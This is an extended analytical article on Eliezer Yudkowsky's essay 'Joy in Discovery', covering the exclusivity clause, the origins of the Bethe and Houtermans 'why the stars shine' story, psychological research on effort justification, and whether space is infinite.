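# Yudkowsky's "Joy in Discovery" and the value of finding things out oneself

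## The essay and the series it belongs to

*Joy in Discovery* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 21 March 2008. Yudkowsky thinks the pleasure of finding something out should not shrink because someone else found it first. He reasons that if you don't know the answer to something, it is a mystery to you even if other people know it, so working it out is as good a reason for joy as if nobody had done so before.

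In an everyday version, you lift the lid off a toilet cistern to see why it stops filling at the right level. You flush, watch the float rise until its arm pushes a valve shut, and feel pleased with yourself. Then you find the same mechanism in every plumbing manual. You understand the cistern as well as before, but some of the pleasure has gone. A reader commenting under the essay remembered a case from primary school. A friend was colour-blind, which the reader took to mean that he mistook red for green and green for red, and the reader could not see how the friend would ever find out. Thinking of this puzzle was "a pretty big high", and the reader felt clever about it for several years, until someone pointed out that other people had already thought of it.

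Yudkowsky uses the term "exclusivity clause" for the condition that a discovery is worth less if someone else already has the answer. He objects to this condition, not to the euphoria. A *first discovery* is finding out something that no one else in one's civilisation knows, as Newton did when he explained the tides. A *personal discovery* is working out something one did not know, whether or not others know it. Every first discovery is also a personal one, so the dispute is over how much of the joy should depend on being first. Yudkowsky grants that being first has a value of its own, because telling one's civilisation something it didn't know does it some good, and that can happen only once per discovery. He distinguishes this good, the discovery's *contribution value*, from the joy of finding out.

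How much the distinction matters depends on how many unsolved problems are left. If only first discovery brings joy, only one person per civilisation can enjoy discovering each truth, and Yudkowsky complains, in jest, that Newton used up much of the physics fun that Earth's descendants will ever have. He calls this perspective "fun-theoretic". Fun Theory is his name for a series of essays, most of them from the following winter, on what would make life worth living in a very good future. Such a future might contain a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. People could then get nearly any answer by asking, which would leave little to find out for someone who can enjoy only first discoveries.

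### From blog post to book

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between 2006 and 2009, he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality and how people fall short of it. In February 2009 he started a separate site, LessWrong, which became the rationalist community's main online meeting place. His several hundred posts from those years are called "the Sequences". In March 2015 MIRI collected around 340 of them in a six-part ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

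The fourth of the six, "Mere Reality", is about how the human world relates to the world that physics describes. One of its sequences, *Joy in the Merely Real*, is about what it feels like to live with a scientific picture of the world, and whether one can be happy doing so. The sequence is Part Q of the book, and "Joy in Discovery" is the second of its twelve essays. The book version is nearly identical to the blog post, with a misprint corrected and a few numerals spelled out.

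### If only the unexplained can delight us

The sequence takes its title from its opening essay, which Yudkowsky published on 20 March 2008, the day before "Joy in Discovery". He begins with *Lamia* (1819), a poem in which John Keats complains that "cold philosophy", meaning science, has explained the rainbow and so moved it into "the dull catalogue of common things". Yudkowsky points out that this catalogue also contains everything else that is known, can be known or follows rules, and therefore everything that exists.

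If you can delight only in what has no explanation, every real thing that charms you now will eventually disappoint you, because everything real can be explained, at least in principle. Unreal things will disappoint you too, because they don't exist. Yudkowsky sees two options. You can accept that something lawful and understood may still be worth caring about, or you can live with incurable boredom.

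This argument doesn't depend on science explaining everything. The evidence for some questions about the distant past is probably gone for good, and someone who loves mysteries could turn to those. But that would be an odd sort of love, since it would be limited to questions that inquiry has failed to answer, and a new method might always answer them.

Explaining a real thing does not abolish it. Yudkowsky made this point in an earlier essay, *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, which discusses another line of the same poem, where philosophy empties the mine of its gnomes. Science explained the gnomes away by showing that the belief in them had causes that did not include any gnomes. It also explained the rainbow, but "the rainbow is still there!" On this reading, Keats grieved for both as if both had gone.

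It is doubtful that Keats deserves this criticism. A commenter under *Fake Reductionism*, another of Yudkowsky's essays on the poem, agreed with the main point but suspected that Keats was using a familiar complaint for poetic purposes rather than making it in earnest. A reader of "Joy in Discovery" argued instead that people rarely faced the rainbow with no explanation at all, since they had God's handiwork or some other story that poets were good at telling. The poet may be mourning the loss of that older explanation, and of the poet's standing as someone to ask. If so, part of the loss was real, and learning to enjoy optics does not make up for it. Yudkowsky's argument still applies to anyone who has the habit of mind he criticizes, though his evidence that people have it is that he knows many who do.

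When Yudkowsky discusses Keats, he already raises the question of the next day's essay. Keats writes that "we" know what the rainbow is made of, but Yudkowsky suspects that Keats did not know the explanation himself, and that merely hearing somebody else did was enough to ruin the rainbow for him. This is the exclusivity clause at its most severe, because Keats lost his pleasure in the mystery without gaining an understanding of rainbows.

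The two essays also share a premise but put it to opposite uses. Yudkowsky holds that nothing is mysterious in itself; if a phenomenon baffles someone, that is a fact about their state of mind, not about the phenomenon. On 20 March he uses this to criticize people who treasure a mystery for being one, since they are only admiring their own ignorance. On 21 March he uses it to argue that the world is still full of mysteries for you, because a mystery is always some particular person's ignorance and you are ignorant of most of the world. He points out that you can clench your fist but probably have no idea which muscles you are using, and in that respect you are no better off than a hunter-gatherer. The two positions are consistent as long as the pleasure lies in solving the mystery rather than keeping it unsolved.

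### Dragons, zebras and ordinary hands

The best-known image of the series comes from its fourth essay, *If You Demand Magic, Magic Won't Help*, published on 22 March 2008. Yudkowsky imagines a world where people can see fire-breathing dragons at the zoo but nobody has ever seen a zebra. Fantasy novels there would be full of zebras, and dragons would bore people. He then discusses stories in which someone from our world enters a magical one and becomes a great sorcerer. Most readers who dream of this were born into a world of science and did not become scientists. He sees little reason to think they would take to spells if spells were real and had to be learned from a book through a lot of study. He argues that people who can't be excited by hang-gliding because it is merely real would not stay excited by real dragons for long either.

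The prediction in this thought experiment is less certain than it looks. The dragon in the zoo is real, but it is also common and easy to visit, while the zebra is both unreal and out of reach. If people did lose interest in dragons, the cause might be familiarity more than the fact that dragons were real. Plenty of people also go to the zoo to see lions, so they may not lose interest at all. The summary of the series in LessWrong Wiki's *Joy in the Merely Real* opens with the same two animals but claims only that "a certain sort of person" would ignore the dragons and chase rumours of zebras. That seems right, and it is enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, since he is trying to persuade that sort of person.

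In the same essay, Yudkowsky discusses a reader who was enthusiastic about a loosely specified theory of Rupert Sheldrake's that would explain, among other things, the symmetry of snowflakes. He asks why the reader is not just as excited about special relativity, which physicists know to be true. He guesses that the reader would stop caring about Sheldrake's theory if schools taught it as accepted fact. The appeal here depends on what other people believe, which brings the case close to the exclusivity clause. Yudkowsky adds that excitement about a law already known to be true will not be wasted.

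*Bind Yourself to Reality*, the third essay in the book's order, gives Yudkowsky's reasons for the series. He was about to take apart things that people hold dear, and he wanted them to see beforehand that they could live with the result. He also wanted to attack the film stereotype that rational people have no feelings. He thinks feelings should attach to what is true. Someone who learns that a lottery ticket is a bad bet can still hope to get rich through a job or a business. Likewise, someone who wants to fly should give up on flying potions and build an aeroplane.

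This advice rests on the principle that an emotion is not irrational if it follows from your best picture of the truth. By that principle, the joy of personal discovery is not silly, since it is true that you did not know something and now do. But the principle does not by itself rule out the extra joy of being first, because that joy can also be a response to a fact. Yudkowsky needs a further argument against the exclusivity clause, and in "Joy in Discovery" he looks for one partly in the size of the universe.

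*Mundane Magic* is more of an exercise than an argument. Yudkowsky proposes listing abilities you have that would seem amazing if they were magic, "or if only a few chosen individuals had them". He calls speech Vibratory Telepathy, describes writing as a way of receiving the thoughts of people thousands of years dead, and calls seeing in depth with two eyes the Mystic Eyes of Depth Perception. The second half of his condition is of more interest here because nearly everybody has these abilities. The exercise makes you forget that for a moment, so you notice how much of your indifference came from other people having them too.

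Redescription can just as easily make ordinary life sound terrible. Under the blog version of *Mundane Magic*, a commenter described it as a set of curses: a dependence on the corpses of plants and animals, with three doses a day, and a daily coma that uses up a third of one's life. Redescription therefore cannot prove that the ordinary is wonderful, but it can show that familiarity has partly shaped our judgment of it, which is all Yudkowsky needs. He wrote *Mundane Magic* on 31 October 2008, seven months after the other essays in the series, and the book's editors added it to the series later.

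### Old news and textbooks

The blog series continued on 24 March 2008 with *The Beauty of Settled Science*, which is about the well-established knowledge found in textbooks. Yudkowsky begins by restating his argument from the previous days that a fact can be beautiful even if someone can explain it, and worth learning even if someone else already knows it. He then adds that a belief is no worse for being widely shared, and that science can be interesting without being controversial or recent.

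His case for this is mostly about reliability. Journalists report what is new, and a result is usually no longer new by the time it is well established. Newspapers don't report that general relativity still governs the planets, for example. So people who follow science through the news mostly see results at the stage when they are most likely to be wrong. Yudkowsky estimates that about half of newsworthy science is wrong, and supposes that the typical press release describes a result that will probably fail to replicate. He cites no data for either claim, but his argument only requires that new results fail more often than old ones and that reporters prefer new ones.

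His second reason is that discoveries build on earlier ones, going back to ideas like Archimedes' account of why boats float, which you can follow without knowing any other science. He compares starting at the frontier to trying to climb only the top half of Everest by standing at the bottom and jumping very hard. Outsiders to a controversy can pick a side, as they can at a football match, but neither gives them the fun of understanding anything. He makes an exception for disputes with practical stakes, since you would want to know if 40% of cancer specialists thought that white socks caused cancer.

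Readers mostly agreed, and several used the comments on *The Beauty of Settled Science* to recommend physics textbooks to each other. One added that popular science gives people the impression that very little is known, and that a textbook corrects this even for someone who can't follow all of it. Another objected to the word "settled" because nobody will find a thing interesting if it is described that way. That is a fair complaint about how to promote science, and Yudkowsky may have shared it, since in the next essay in the book he proposes that journalists spend every 1 April reporting great discoveries of the past as though they had just happened. A few days later, in "To Spread Science, Keep It Secret", he toyed with hiding science altogether so that people would want it.

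This praise of textbooks is consistent with "Joy in Discovery", even though the essay opens with Yudkowsky's remark that he has more fun discovering things for himself than reading about them in textbooks. He calls this preference "right and proper", and even counts it as an advantage of unsolved problems that nobody can spoil them for you. But he never tells people in the essay to avoid textbooks. He objects to the idea that a question stops being interesting once somebody has answered it. A person who drops that idea has more reason to open a textbook, because it is full of things they do not yet know.

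One reader asked Yudkowsky whether it was worth the effort to work out what you could look up, and suggested that after some time on a problem it makes sense to go to the library. Another reader replied that looking up the solution isn't discovery but doesn't rule it out, because discovery is the moment when the pieces fit together, and that can happen with the book open. Yudkowsky lists test problems among a good textbook's merits, and their purpose is to bring about such moments. *Joy in discovery*, the LessWrong wiki's entry on the idea, makes the similar point that a truth does not carry a tag marked "known" once someone has found it. What one person has learned by connecting their beliefs to the evidence, another can learn in the same way. On the entry's discussion page, Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, objected that discovery often consists less in gathering facts about the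 world than in acquiring the concepts needed to look at it, which somebody has to describe to you before you can start.

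## Why being the first to solve a problem feels so good

Near the start of *Joy in Discovery*, Yudkowsky tells a story about one of the first physicists to realize that nuclear fusion powers the stars. On a walk one night, the physicist's girlfriend remarks on how beautiful the stars are, and he replies that right now he is the only man in the world who knows why they shine. Yudkowsky uses the story to illustrate the "tremendous high" that people report when they are the first to solve a major mystery, and he tries to explain it.

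### The man who knew why the stars shine

Yudkowsky mentions two physicists who may have made the remark, Fritz Houtermans and Hans Bethe. Houtermans told a version of the story himself. In 1929 he and a British colleague, Robert Atkinson, published a theory of how fusion could heat a star. In his 1956 history of the atomic scientists, *Heller als tausend Sonnen*, Jungk quotes Houtermans's account of the evening after they finished the paper. He was walking with a pretty girl who admired the stars, and he boasted a little that he had known since the day before why they twinkled. She showed no reaction, and he guessed that she didn't care.

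Houtermans does not say here that he was the only one who knew. Atkinson knew too, and the two discussed their paper with the physicist George Gamow before publishing it, according to *E. Amaldi, C. Dilworth, G.P.S. Occhialini on F.G. Houtermans* (Tucci, 2024). They also knew less than the story suggests. Kragh (2022) points out in *Before Bethe* that the astronomer Arthur Eddington had already proposed in 1920 that stars turn hydrogen into helium. Atkinson and Houtermans used the new quantum mechanics to calculate how particles could get inside a nucleus at a star's temperature, but they left open the possibility that stars shine by annihilating matter. Bethe gave the first satisfactory theory in the late 1930s.

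The line about being the only one who knew fits Bethe better. In *Obituary: Hans Albrecht Bethe, 1906-2005*, a younger colleague recalls asking Bethe, then in his nineties, about it over dinner. The colleague had heard that Bethe, trying to impress his fiancée, Rose, told her he was probably the only person on Earth who understood why the stars shone. Bethe grinned a bit sheepishly, and Rose confirmed the story. That is fairly good evidence, though it comes some sixty years after the walk.

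The physicist Richard Feynman did a lot to spread the story. *Section 3–4 Astronomy* (2017), a commentary on his lectures, documents that he told it about an unnamed man in 1963 and about Eddington in a 1988 book. The commentary casts doubt on the Eddington version by noting that he was a Quaker who never married. A better reason for doubt is that Eddington didn't think he had the answer. *Reluctant Pioneer of Nuclear Astrophysics* (Kragh, 2021) describes him wavering between fusion and annihilation throughout the 1920s, and in 1926 he wrote that "we are still groping for a clue". One commenter on the essay had heard the story about James Clerk Maxwell and starlight, and another concluded from the different versions that it never happened to anyone. That conclusion goes too far, given what Rose Bethe said.

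Even Bethe may have been wrong about being the only one, because Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a German physicist, independently arrived at one of Bethe's main reactions at about the same time. If Bethe was wrong, he enjoyed being first because he didn't know he shared the discovery. One commenter guessed that most people who feel this high only think they have solved a major mystery. Solvers can feel the high even when their belief about their discovery is false, so whatever causes it must work through what they believe.

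### Struggle that ends in understanding

Yudkowsky offers three explanations, ordered from most to least charitable. The first is that people rarely spend months on a problem whose answer they could look up in a library, so mostly people working on unsolved problems get the full experience of a long struggle. They attack the problem from every side and get nowhere until one idea makes all the pieces fit at once, which he compares to solving a dozen locked-room murders with a single clue.

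If this is right, the joy doesn't depend on whether somebody else already has the answer. Someone who spends a year on a solved problem and works it out without help should feel what its first solver felt. The only trouble with solved problems is that the answer is easy to look up. A commenter described losing the taste for computer adventure games for this reason. Players used to struggle with a puzzle for weeks and get a little high when they solved it. Now they can find the solution online as soon as they get frustrated, and they can't help looking.

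Yudkowsky adds that the struggle gives the solver a better understanding that includes all the clues. He thinks people who are told the answer can't get this understanding unless they spend months studying the problem in its historical context. Educational research partly supports this, but only for a particular kind of struggle.

Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, pooled 108 studies that compared people who found things out unaided with people who received explicit teaching. The taught group did better by 0.38 standard deviations, which puts the average taught learner ahead of about 65% of the unaided ones. In a second analysis, of 56 studies, people who made discoveries with help, such as feedback or worked examples, did 0.30 standard deviations better than people who received other kinds of instruction.

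These findings are evidence against trying to learn a subject without being taught. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, because he is talking about people who succeed after months of work. Most of the learners in these studies had far less time, and many of those left to themselves presumably never found the answer.

Research on "productive failure" comes closer to what he describes. Students first try to solve a problem that is too hard for them, usually fail, and then get a lesson on it. In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies, which made 166 comparisons between this order and the usual one, in which the lesson comes first. Students who tried the problem first did better by 0.36 standard deviations, mainly in understanding concepts and applying them to new problems. In the second to fifth grades, the results favoured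 teaching first.

So being stuck for a while does seem to help people understand an answer, even if they end up hearing it from a teacher. This supports Yudkowsky's view that struggle deepens understanding, but it also means that people can gain that understanding without the high, since the students didn't crack the problem themselves.

Philosophers disagree about whether you can give someone understanding just by telling them something. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a fire officer tells a child that faulty wiring caused the fire that burned down the child's house. The child now knows why the house burned down, but doesn't understand why, because they have no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining the matter in your own words and working out what would happen in a similar case.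 A listener can learn a fact from one sentence but usually needs practice to acquire an ability.

Kenneth Boyd (2017) replies in *Testifying Understanding* that some understanding is easy enough to pass on by telling. An electrician who hears that the wiring was faulty understands straight away why the fire started, because they already know the rest. That seems right, and it suggests that how much a listener understands from being told depends on how much they have already worked out or learned.

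Yudkowsky is also too generous to first discoverers. He says Maxwell's equations were more fun to discover than to read about, and they surely were. But Maxwell had about twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others condensed into the four that students now learn. A good student today may see how they fit together more clearly than Maxwell did. Houtermans likewise understood the stars less well than someone who has read a modern textbook chapter on them. Readers miss what discoverers gain by struggling with a problem, but they benefit from the work done on it since.

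### Valuing what was hard to get

The "slightly less charitable" explanation is effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. Psychologists usually attribute it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. After spending two years on a problem, it is more comfortable to think the answer is wonderful than to admit that it is dull and the time was wasted.

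This explanation also predicts that solving an old problem still brings joy. Someone who solves it unaided has worked as hard as the first solver did, and perhaps has more need to justify the effort, since they could have looked up the answer.

The two explanations make the same prediction, so Yudkowsky offers a test to tell them apart. He sees nothing wrong with preferring to solve a puzzle because you enjoy the thinking. But he asks whether you would find the answer more interesting, important or surprising if you were charged $100 for it than if you got it for free. Paying adds nothing to your understanding and gives you no extra thinking to enjoy, so if the answer seems better anyway, you are valuing it for what it cost. He suspects that many people do this, and half-jokingly suggests that they might find evolution more satisfying if they had to go through a fearsome initiation to hear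 about it.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a passing reference to studies in which fraternity pledges valued the fraternity more after a harsher initiation. In the classic experiment, *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, Aronson and Mills (1959) recruited 63 college women, rather than fraternity pledges, to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, a third had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Another third read milder words aloud, and the rest had no test. All of them then listened to a recording of the group they had supposedly joined, made as dull as possible. The discussion's average total rating was 97.6 among women who took the severe test, 81.8 among those who took the mild test and 80.2 among those who had no test.

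The obscene passages may simply have put the women in the mood for a discussion of sex. Gerard and Mathewson (1966) therefore used electric shocks instead of the reading, and people who received stronger shocks as an initiation still liked a dull group more than those who received weaker ones.

More recent results are less favourable to effort justification. Cimino and Thomas (2022), in *Does Hazing Actually Increase Group Solidarity?*, followed 126 recruits through months of hazing at an American fraternity, the setting Yudkowsky mentions. The harshness of the hazing did little to predict how attached the recruits felt to the group. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested a different prediction of dissonance theory in 39 laboratories by asking students to write an essay against their own views. Students who were free to refuse should have had more need to justify what they wrote, but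 their attitudes shifted no more than those of students who had no choice. Neither project repeated the 1959 experiment, so effort justification may still be real, but it looks less dependable than it did when Yudkowsky wrote. These studies also did not test people solving problems.

Yudkowsky's other example is that people prefer the same wine when it comes from a more expensive bottle. Plassmann, O'Doherty, Shiv and Rangel (2008), in *Marketing Actions Can Modulate Neural Representations of Experienced Pleasantness*, had 20 people in a brain scanner taste three Cabernets that they believed were five. The researchers presented one wine at both $5 and $45, and another at both $10 and $90. People liked the same wine more at the higher price, and activity rose in a brain area that tracks how pleasant an experience is. When they tasted the wines again eight weeks later without seeing prices,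 the difference was gone.

The tasters never paid for the wine, so this result doesn't show effort justification. They took the price as a sign of quality, and that expectation changed how the wine tasted to them. The same thing could happen in the $100 test, because people might reasonably assume that an expensive answer is a good one. A fairer version would be to tell everyone that the answer costs $100 and then excuse a random half from paying. If those who paid still liked the answer more, effort justification would be the better explanation.

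### Beating everyone else

Yudkowsky's "really uncharitable" explanation is that being first feels good because it brings status. He compares it to caring only whether your house is bigger than your neighbours', so that you would be happy with two rooms if they had one. On this view, solving a problem that someone else has already solved should bring no joy, because you haven't beaten anybody, even though you worked as hard and understood as much as the first solver.

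That prediction needs qualifying, because people mostly compare themselves with those around them. A student who is the only one in the class to prove a theorem has beaten the class, even if the theorem is 2,000 years old. The joy should end if you find out that your rivals solved the problem first. The commenter who felt clever for years about his colour-blindness puzzle may be an example, since the feeling ended when he learned that others had thought of it.

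People care about relative position in some things. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, found that about half of the people they surveyed would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. They cared most about relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in holiday time. Discovery might resemble either, since the credit for it is a lot like praise, while an afternoon spent enjoying a puzzle is more like holiday time.

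Feynman's experience suggests that the joy doesn't always depend on being first. *Section 3–4 Astronomy* quotes him on a night in 1957 when he believed that, for the only time in his career, he knew a law of nature that nobody else knew. In the same passage of his memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, he adds that Murray Gell-Mann had worked out the same theory, as had the physicists George Sudarshan and Robert Marshak, but that finding this out later did not spoil his fun. This is a counterexample to the status explanation, although Feynman was already famous and still got a good share of the credit.

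### What readers said about their own motives

Several commenters on *Joy in Discovery* described how discovery felt to them. These anecdotes come from people who chose to reply to an essay on the subject, and people are often wrong about their own motives. Still, they help show what the three explanations leave out.

One researcher thought the status explanation was true of all good scientists. He said he would get little done without the prospect of a big gain in status. After another reader called this a bit sad, he imagined stealing an idea and getting everyone to credit him with it, and realized that this would give him no pleasure. He decided that he really wanted validation, meaning proof of his own ability, and that status usually comes with it.

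Stolen credit brings status without proving your ability. Solving an old problem unaided does prove it, even though it brings little status, so the researcher should be able to enjoy an old problem if he is right about himself. A cryptographer who had briefly known something that nobody else did gave a similar account. He liked the prospect of status but cared more about having an external measure of how well he was doing. But his measure was whether other people had managed to find the same thing, so an old problem would be worth less to him because somebody has already solved it.

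Another commenter was writing a toy operating system that crashed every time he turned on multitasking. After several weeks, he found the bug by stepping through the machine instructions one at a time. He got "a really great feeling" from this, and concluded that the high comes mainly from solving something you have worked on for a long time. The bug mattered to nobody else, so status is an unlikely explanation. But the bug was in his own code, so he was also the first person to solve it, as he noticed himself. We can't tell from his case whether he would have felt the same if somebody else had known the answer.

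A better example for that purpose is a commenter who did not think they had ever discovered anything big and original but still enjoyed finding things out. They described the joy as a feeling of power over the world, because they had understood something and could now do more.

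## Does it matter that someone else already knows?

People may enjoy a discovery less on learning that others made it first because they have lost status, or because the effort now looks wasted. Whatever the cause, it is a separate question whether the reaction makes sense. Yudkowsky thinks it does not, and in the second half of *Joy in Discovery* he argues roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that finding something out is a reason for joy only if nobody else already knows it. This is the exclusivity clause in its strictest form.
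2. Then each truth can delight only one person per civilisation.
3. The universe is infinite, or keeps branching, so somebody somewhere already knows the answer to any question that has one.
4. So nobody ever has a reason for joy in finding anything out.
5. That is absurd, so the exclusivity clause is wrong. A thing is a mystery to you if you don't know it, whatever anyone else knows.

The joke about Newton using up the fun in physics is part of the step about one person per civilisation. The essay's epigraph is a remark by the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who called Newton the most fortunate of geniuses because there is only one system of the world to establish. But scarcity alone doesn't refute the clause, since climbers may value the first ascent of a mountain partly because only one party can make it. One reader replied that truths will never run out, quoting the mathematician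 Paul Erdős on mathematics being infinite. An endless supply helps people who can do original mathematics but leaves everyone else with little to enjoy.

So Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that somebody always knows already, and he applies it even to questions of biology and history. One reader was about to describe debugging as original discovery, but noticed that the claim rules this out too, because somewhere a duplicate of the programmer has already fixed the same bug.

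### Three kinds of infinity

Yudkowsky describes reality as "spatially infinite, inflationarily branching, and branching via decoherence". These match three of the four kinds of parallel universe that Tegmark distinguished in *Parallel Universes* (2003).

The simplest is endless space. If space goes on forever and matter fills it fairly evenly, there are infinitely many regions as large as the one we can see. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that quantum mechanics limits how finely two histories can differ, so only finitely many distinct histories can happen in a region of a given size over a given time. With infinitely many regions, every history that has any chance of happening will almost certainly happen infinitely often. Tegmark estimates that the nearest exact copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away, a number with 10^29 zeros.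 The distance to the edge of what we can see, about 4 × 10^26 metres, has only 27 digits.

Most cosmologists think the very early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion. In most versions of the theory, inflation stopped in our region but continues elsewhere, because the inflating regions grow faster than they decay. New "island universes" therefore keep forming, and Knobe and colleagues argue that each is infinite as seen from inside.

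Decoherence occurs when a quantum system interacts with its surroundings and its possible outcomes stop interfering with one another. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all of those outcomes happen, each in its own branch of the world. Yudkowsky probably mentions "other decoherent Earths" in connection with history because some of them would share our past. A historian on a distant copy of Earth knows what happened there, which arguably does not answer a question about our Caesar. But a branch that split from ours after Caesar's death shares our Caesar, and a letter that burned in our branch may have survived in that one.

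### Is space really infinite?

Yudkowsky attributes these infinities to "the Standard Model of physics", which usually means the theory of elementary particles. That theory doesn't specify the size of space. The relevant theory is the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, which assumes that space is flat, according to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026). In flat space, the geometry we learn at school holds over very large distances.

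Cosmologists test this by measuring a number called Ω_K. It is zero if space is flat, negative if space is closed (curved like the surface of a sphere, but in three dimensions) and positive if space is open (curved the opposite way). A closed space must be finite. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines a large survey of galaxies and other distant objects with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can see. It gives 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which is consistent with flat space but leans slightly towards open. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) left out the microwave background and also found a mild preference for open space, with much larger uncertainties. Earlier analyses of the microwave background alone had pointed towards closed space.

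Even a perfect measurement of zero curvature would not show that space is infinite. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call it a long-standing misconception that curvature tells you whether space is infinite. Flat space can be connected in 18 different ways, some of them finite. In the simplest finite one, space is like a room where you leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite wall. Open space can be finite too. If our universe were small enough, matching circles would appear in different parts of the microwave background, but astronomers have looked for them and found none. They infer from this that the shortest trip around the universe and back to us is at least about as long as the visible universe is wide. That still allows a finite universe not much larger than the part we can see.

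So Yudkowsky was stating a common assumption as though it were an established result. Tegmark, for example, called infinite space "rather uncontroversial" in 2003. The other two infinities aren't established either. Endless inflation is an extrapolation from a theory that cosmologists can test only in our own region, and even Knobe and colleagues, who call their endless regions "unquestionably real", say the reality of the many worlds is controversial.

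This damages the argument less than one might expect. Newton was not the first to explain gravity if a physicist in even one earlier civilisation had done so, and a very large finite universe might well contain such a civilisation. Yudkowsky needs an infinite universe only for the claim that, for every question, someone somewhere knows the answer. Another version of his argument needs no cosmology. If the exclusivity clause covered the whole universe, you would need better measurements of the curvature of space (Ω_K) to know whether to be pleased about understanding your toilet cistern, and it is hard to believe that the two are related.

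### Who counts as someone else?

A commenter asked why one couldn't take joy only in finding out "what no one in the Solar System knows". People do make such discoveries, so this standard avoids the absurdity of counting the whole universe. Yudkowsky's argument also shifts from counting the people in one civilisation, which makes the joy scarce, to counting everyone in existence, which makes it impossible.

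The Solar System is an arbitrary boundary, but another reader suggested a better one, our past light cone, which is everything from which a signal travelling no faster than light could have reached us by now. That reader would not be surprised if Newton was the first within it. The cone contains only a finite part of even an infinite universe, so nothing guarantees that it contains another Newton. It is also a less arbitrary boundary, because nobody outside it could have told us the answer.

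A third commenter put this more simply, saying that somebody on an alternate Earth may know the answer, but your neighbour "can tell you". This is the best of the objections, because it explains why we don't mind that a distant Newton may have found the answer first.

Yudkowsky can answer by pointing to contribution value, which he concedes is in limited supply, like Nobel Prizes. If your neighbour can already tell people the answer, your telling them does little good, and you could have spent the time on something else. But your neighbour's knowledge doesn't change how ignorant you were before you solved the problem or how much you understand now.

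Suppose you prove a theorem that a recluse in the next valley proved last year and kept secret. If he died yesterday, you are the only person in the Solar System who knows it, but not if he is still alive. It would be odd if his death changed how pleased you should be, since your work, your understanding and what everyone else learns from you are the same either way. Other people's knowledge matters only if it was available, because only then does it affect your contribution.

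If it feels good to help an old lady across the street, one reader asked, how must it feel to give something to the trillions of people who do not exist yet? The reader thought the joy of contributing should be greater for a discovery that would otherwise have taken a long time than for one that was about to happen anyway, such as the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick were racing Linus Pauling to find. That seems right, because the value of contributing a discovery depends on how much longer people would have had to wait for it.

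Yudkowsky asks why a discovery should be worth less just because someone else already knows the answer, but his concession gives one reason, which is that the discovery does less good. The exclusivity clause is therefore often true of a discovery's total value, and he can reject it only as a claim about the joy of finding out. Even then, the infinite universe doesn't help him much against someone who cares only about being first among people they could have asked. Such a person isn't contradicting themselves, and the better objection is that they are ignoring something good that has happened to them.

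### Can you decide what to enjoy?

Yudkowsky concludes that the joy of finding out is either personal or nonexistent, and adds, "I prefer to say it's personal". A commenter doubts that preferring it is enough, since people motivated by status can't make themselves love puzzles by declaring that they do.

The exclusivity clause could be a claim about what does cause joy or about what should. As a claim about causes, it would mean that people feel joy only when they think they are first. An infinite universe is no evidence against this, because people react to what they believe about their rivals, and hardly anyone thinks of a duplicate 10^(10^29) metres away as a rival. To find out whether joy depends on being first, you would have to study people who learn that they weren't, such as Feynman, who found that others had already discovered his law.

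The clause could be wrong about what should give us joy even if everyone obeyed it. Many people fear flying more than driving, and their fear is out of proportion to the danger even if accident statistics don't cure it. Likewise, someone who stops enjoying a discovery when they see that it was published earlier has still learned something, and has reason to be glad even if they can't feel glad.

How far they can manage it probably depends on why the pleasure disappeared. An argument may change the mind of someone who thinks that rediscoveries don't count, but someone who wanted to beat a rival has still lost. Another commenter allowed that sustained effort might shift your motives, but only if you have a deeper motive for making it. Yudkowsky himself found it "quite uplifting" to realise that somebody somewhere already knows everything, though he was presumably easy to persuade. The LessWrong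 wiki's entry on the idea, by Zack M. Davis, Vladimir Nesov and others, says that many aspiring rationalists find the argument compelling, but that "your mileage may vary."

### Adding up odd numbers

A small piece of mathematics can illustrate what being first adds to a discovery. Summing the odd numbers from 1 gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. These totals are all squares, and in general the first *n* odd numbers sum to *n*².

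You can see why by drawing dots. One dot with three more around it in an L shape makes a square two dots wide. Five more dots in a larger L make a square three dots wide. To enlarge a square *n* dots wide by one dot each way, you need *n* dots along one side, *n* along the next and one for the corner. That is 2*n* + 1, which is always the next odd number.

Four people could come to know the formula in different ways. One hears it from a friend, one sees the drawing, one works out the proof alone without knowing that it exists, and one is the first person to find the proof.

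| | Truth | Understanding | Experience of solving it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the formula | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shown the drawing | Yes | Yes | A little | No |
| Finds the proof alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| First ever to find it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they tell anyone |

The person who hears the formula can use it to add up the first hundred odd numbers (10,000) but doesn't know why it works. The drawing shows why. It may also give a little of the experience of solving the problem, because you still have to notice that the L shapes always fit. The person who works alone gets the whole experience, and Yudkowsky argues that it is no different if somebody in ancient Greece had it too. Apart from any fame, the first discoverer's only advantage is having contributed something new.

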